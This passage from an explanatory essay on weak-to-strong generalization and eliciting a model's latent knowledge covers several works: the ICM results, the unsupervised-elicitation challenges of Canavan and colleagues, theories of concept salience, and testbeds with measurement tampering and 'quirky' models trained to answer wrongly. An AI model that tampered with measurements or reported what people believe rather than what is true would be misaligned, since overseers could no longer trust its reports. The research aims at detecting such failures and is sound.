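Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. In the table below, the supplied labels are the ones that came with the datasets. Each helpfulness label came from one human annotator.

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
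| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The blog task is the most relevant one here because people are bad at it. Five annotators chose correctly in 60 per cent of the test pairs, and only 53.8 per cent of the labels they produced for the model to learn from were right. Prompting the model with those labels failed to bring out its full ability, while ICM did almost as well as training on the true labels. The true labels came from what the bloggers had said about themselves, so they didn't depend on anyone's skill at guessing.

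This study probably belongs in the first row of the opening table, but it comes as close as any of these experiments to the second, where people can ask the question but only the system has the concepts needed to answer it. Five annotators know less about writing style than people do collectively, and the model may have relied on cues that a linguist would recognise. The study doesn't report which cues the model used.

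Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model certainly had the concept of the sun, but nothing in the question made it salient. So even if a model has the concept its supervisors want, that concept may not be salient for the question they ask.

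When the stakes are high, someone has to check which concept ICM has found. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to confirm that a model was interpreting its instructions as they intended. They used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average it matched one trained with human labels. Although the ICM training used no human labels, most of the testing still relied on them. The researchers judged both assistants with a company reward model, and in the smaller experiments they compared answers with benchmark labels.

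### Testbeds where the experimenters know the secret

Experimenters can also create a gap between what a model knows and what it reports, and then try to close it. Burns and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark for measurement tampering, which means making the measurements look right without achieving what they are supposed to measure, as when a thief puts a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned "quirky" language models to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts, then tested whether a probe could still find the right answers inside the model.

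Experimenters can score these tests because they arranged the tampering or the errors themselves. The model's hidden knowledge is therefore something that people know and can describe. These tests are useful for finding methods that fail to bring out even this kind of knowledge.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make elicitation look too easy. In those datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, there are about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has an answer the model can give. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test methods that need no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions.

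All the tests used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Some methods prompted the model, either with only a question or with examples it had labelled itself over several rounds. The others trained probes. One was CCS, and another, principal component analysis (PCA), used the direction along which the model's activity differed most between the "Yes" and "No" versions. An easy-to-hard probe learned from true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tried two methods of their own. They combined CCS with the easy-to-hard probe, and they built ensembles that pooled the predictions of up to 256 probes, in case at least one had learned the right concept.

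#### Features more salient than truth

In the first set of tests, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. The researchers added a distraction unrelated to which solution was right. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features. It is also the most like the human simulator, since a method that follows it reports what somebody believes.

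The methods had more trouble with features that occur naturally. One dataset contained political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched a statement's leaning better than its accuracy. On online comments, with a prompt about sexually explicit content, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched whether a comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit. The PCA ensembles failed this test, and the method that had the model label its own examples did better.

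#### Training sets with few bad examples

A company looking for malicious code will have plenty of examples of safe code and perhaps none of malicious code. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used the training set scored above 0.75.

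The easy-to-hard probe didn't use the training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. That a probe trained on comparing numbers could recognise malicious commands at all is a little surprising. This is one of the study's more encouraging results, though it evidently depends on the model.

The results on maths problems were less clear-cut. As the researchers expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. But when every solution was wrong, the two methods unexpectedly did as well as with a balanced set, or better.

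#### Questions without an answer

The last challenge mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / (½ Var(*G*) + ½ Var(*P*) + ¼ (μ<sub>G</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>)²)

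Here *G* is the set of maths scores, *P* is the set of political scores, and the two μs are their averages. Relative confidence is 100 per cent if the correct solutions all score 1, the wrong ones all score −1 and every opinion scores 0, and it is 50 per cent if the political scores are spread in the same way as the maths scores. Every method without full supervision stayed below 60 per cent, including some that were good at the maths.

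*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by the same team, reports that some methods had learned to tell maths from politics instead of true from false. The model that labelled its own examples ended up treating all politically liberal answers as correct.

#### Failures that nobody would notice

No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and the two approaches the researchers hoped would help did so only sometimes. The study left out methods that fine-tune the model, including weak-to-strong training, so it doesn't test ICM followed by fine-tuning. The researchers also admit that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic.

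The researchers used the true answers for more than scoring. CCS and PCA find a direction in the model's activity but can't determine which end of it means "true", so the researchers chose the end that matched the answers better. They also took activity from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary maths problems. A few easy questions would probably be enough to choose the right end. Telling whether a probe tracks truth or political leaning takes many more answers, and without them the probe's output looks equally confident in both cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they become catastrophic, for example if a company used these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

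People can name all the rival features in the study, because the researchers had to add them or find labels for them. A system with concepts people lack might also represent some of those concepts more prominently than truth. They could mislead an elicitation method as political leaning did, and nobody would know to test for them.

### What the theories assume about the wanted concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise, mathematical account of the role of salience. It treats a strong model as a mixture of concepts. Each concept gives its own answer to a question and has a weight that determines how likely the model is to use that concept. The weak supervisor demonstrates one concept imperfectly, and the strong model must work out which concept the supervisor means and then apply its own better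 version.

One example is a weak model that answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it wrongly names John Wayne. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such answers taught it the style but made its answers less accurate. The researchers instead put some of the weak model's answers in the prompt and had GPT-3.5 answer the remaining questions. It replied as a pirate and correctly named Paul Newman. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these improved answers, it kept most of its accuracy.

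Their theorem limits how large the final error can be. Ignoring constant factors, one part of the limit is

((1 − α\*) / α\*) · *e*<sup>−*n*ρ</sup>

where α\* is the model's initial weight on the wanted concept, *n* is the number of weak examples in the prompt, and ρ measures how informative each example is. The weight α\* corresponds roughly to salience. Take ρ = 0.1, and suppose we want this part to be no more than 0.01. If α\* is 10 per cent, we need about 68 examples. If it is only 0.1 per cent, we need about 115. On this account low salience is a modest obstacle that more examples can overcome. But if the model doesn't have the concept at all, α\* is zero and no number of examples is enough.

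How well the supervisor understands the concept also matters. For a supervisor with systematic errors, ρ is proportional to the square of the overlap between the supervisor's version of the concept and the correct one. If the overlap is halved, the student needs four times as many examples. If there is no overlap, examples don't help, however prominent the concept is in the student.

The theorem also assumes that the supervisor's version does not overlap with any of the student's other concepts. This excludes the human simulator, because if a model has a concept of what people would say, human labels match that concept perfectly and every further example is more evidence for it. The weak models in the experiments made factual mistakes that GPT-3.5 had no special concept for, so the experiments tested the theorem fairly, but on an easy version of the problem.

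*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reaches a less hopeful result. It treats fine-tuning as learning how much weight to give each feature the model already represents. In this setting, the student falls short of its ceiling to the extent that the right answer depends on features that the student represents well and its supervisor doesn't.

The turbine blade example shows why. Suppose a blade's risk of cracking is 3 times its stress plus the value of the hidden variable, and the two are unrelated. The engineers know only about stress, so their labels equal 3 times the stress. A machine that represents both quantities will fit those labels best by giving stress a weight of 3 and the hidden variable a weight of zero. Training therefore makes the machine's predictions ignore the hidden variable, even though the machine represents it. If the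 engineers' labels also depended on something the machine doesn't represent, such as smudges on the drawings, the machine couldn't copy the resulting errors and would do better than the engineers in that respect.

In this theory, the student improves on its supervisor by failing to reproduce the supervisor's errors, and the labels don't draw out features the supervisor lacks. Xue and colleagues tested a measure based on the theory on 150 small networks and 52 language models. It predicted the trends in weak-to-strong performance well, even when they fine-tuned whole language models. They could calculate the measure without labels but needed labels to confirm that it worked.

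The two theories disagree about the blades because Xue and colleagues' student sets the weight of each feature separately, while Somerstep and colleagues' student chooses between complete concepts. If the machine already had a concept of "blades that will crack" that included the hidden variable, the engineers' labels might lead it to use that concept, and therefore the hidden variable. But this would also require the machine to have no equally prominent concept of the engineers' theory, because that concept would fit their labels better.

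Other theoretical work gives pretraining a similar role. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already put it close enough to a good solution. The student then improves until the supervisor's bias prevents further gains. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a network that starts with some information about where the target feature lies. Training on weak labels helps the network find the feature, and stopping early preserves its knowledge of other tasks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) mentions the related result that early stopping is essential in certain simple networks when the student is much larger than its teacher. The benefit of early stopping agrees with Burns and colleagues' observation that their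 students' accuracy rose and then fell.

| Theory | What it assumes about the wanted concept | What limits the student |
|---|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues | It is one of the concepts the student already has, and the supervisor's version overlaps with it | Too few examples, or a poor supervisor |
| Xue and colleagues | The student can express it by weighting features it already represents | Dependence on features the supervisor doesn't represent well |
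| Yao and colleagues | Pretraining has put the student close to it | The supervisor's bias |
| *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | The student starts with partial information about where it lies | Training for too long, which can damage other knowledge |

These theories model a supervisor as a source of imperfect labels and a concept as a direction or a function, so none of them requires that a person have the concept. They do require that the student's earlier training has prepared it for the concept and that the supervisor's labels carry some information about it.

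Burns and colleagues make a similar assumption when they explain how weak-to-strong training could help align a superhuman system. They assume that the system will have a concept, such as honesty, that applies to unfamiliar cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the system understands. They also assume that this concept will be natural enough to the system for training to elicit it. They list this among the assumptions that researchers still need to test.
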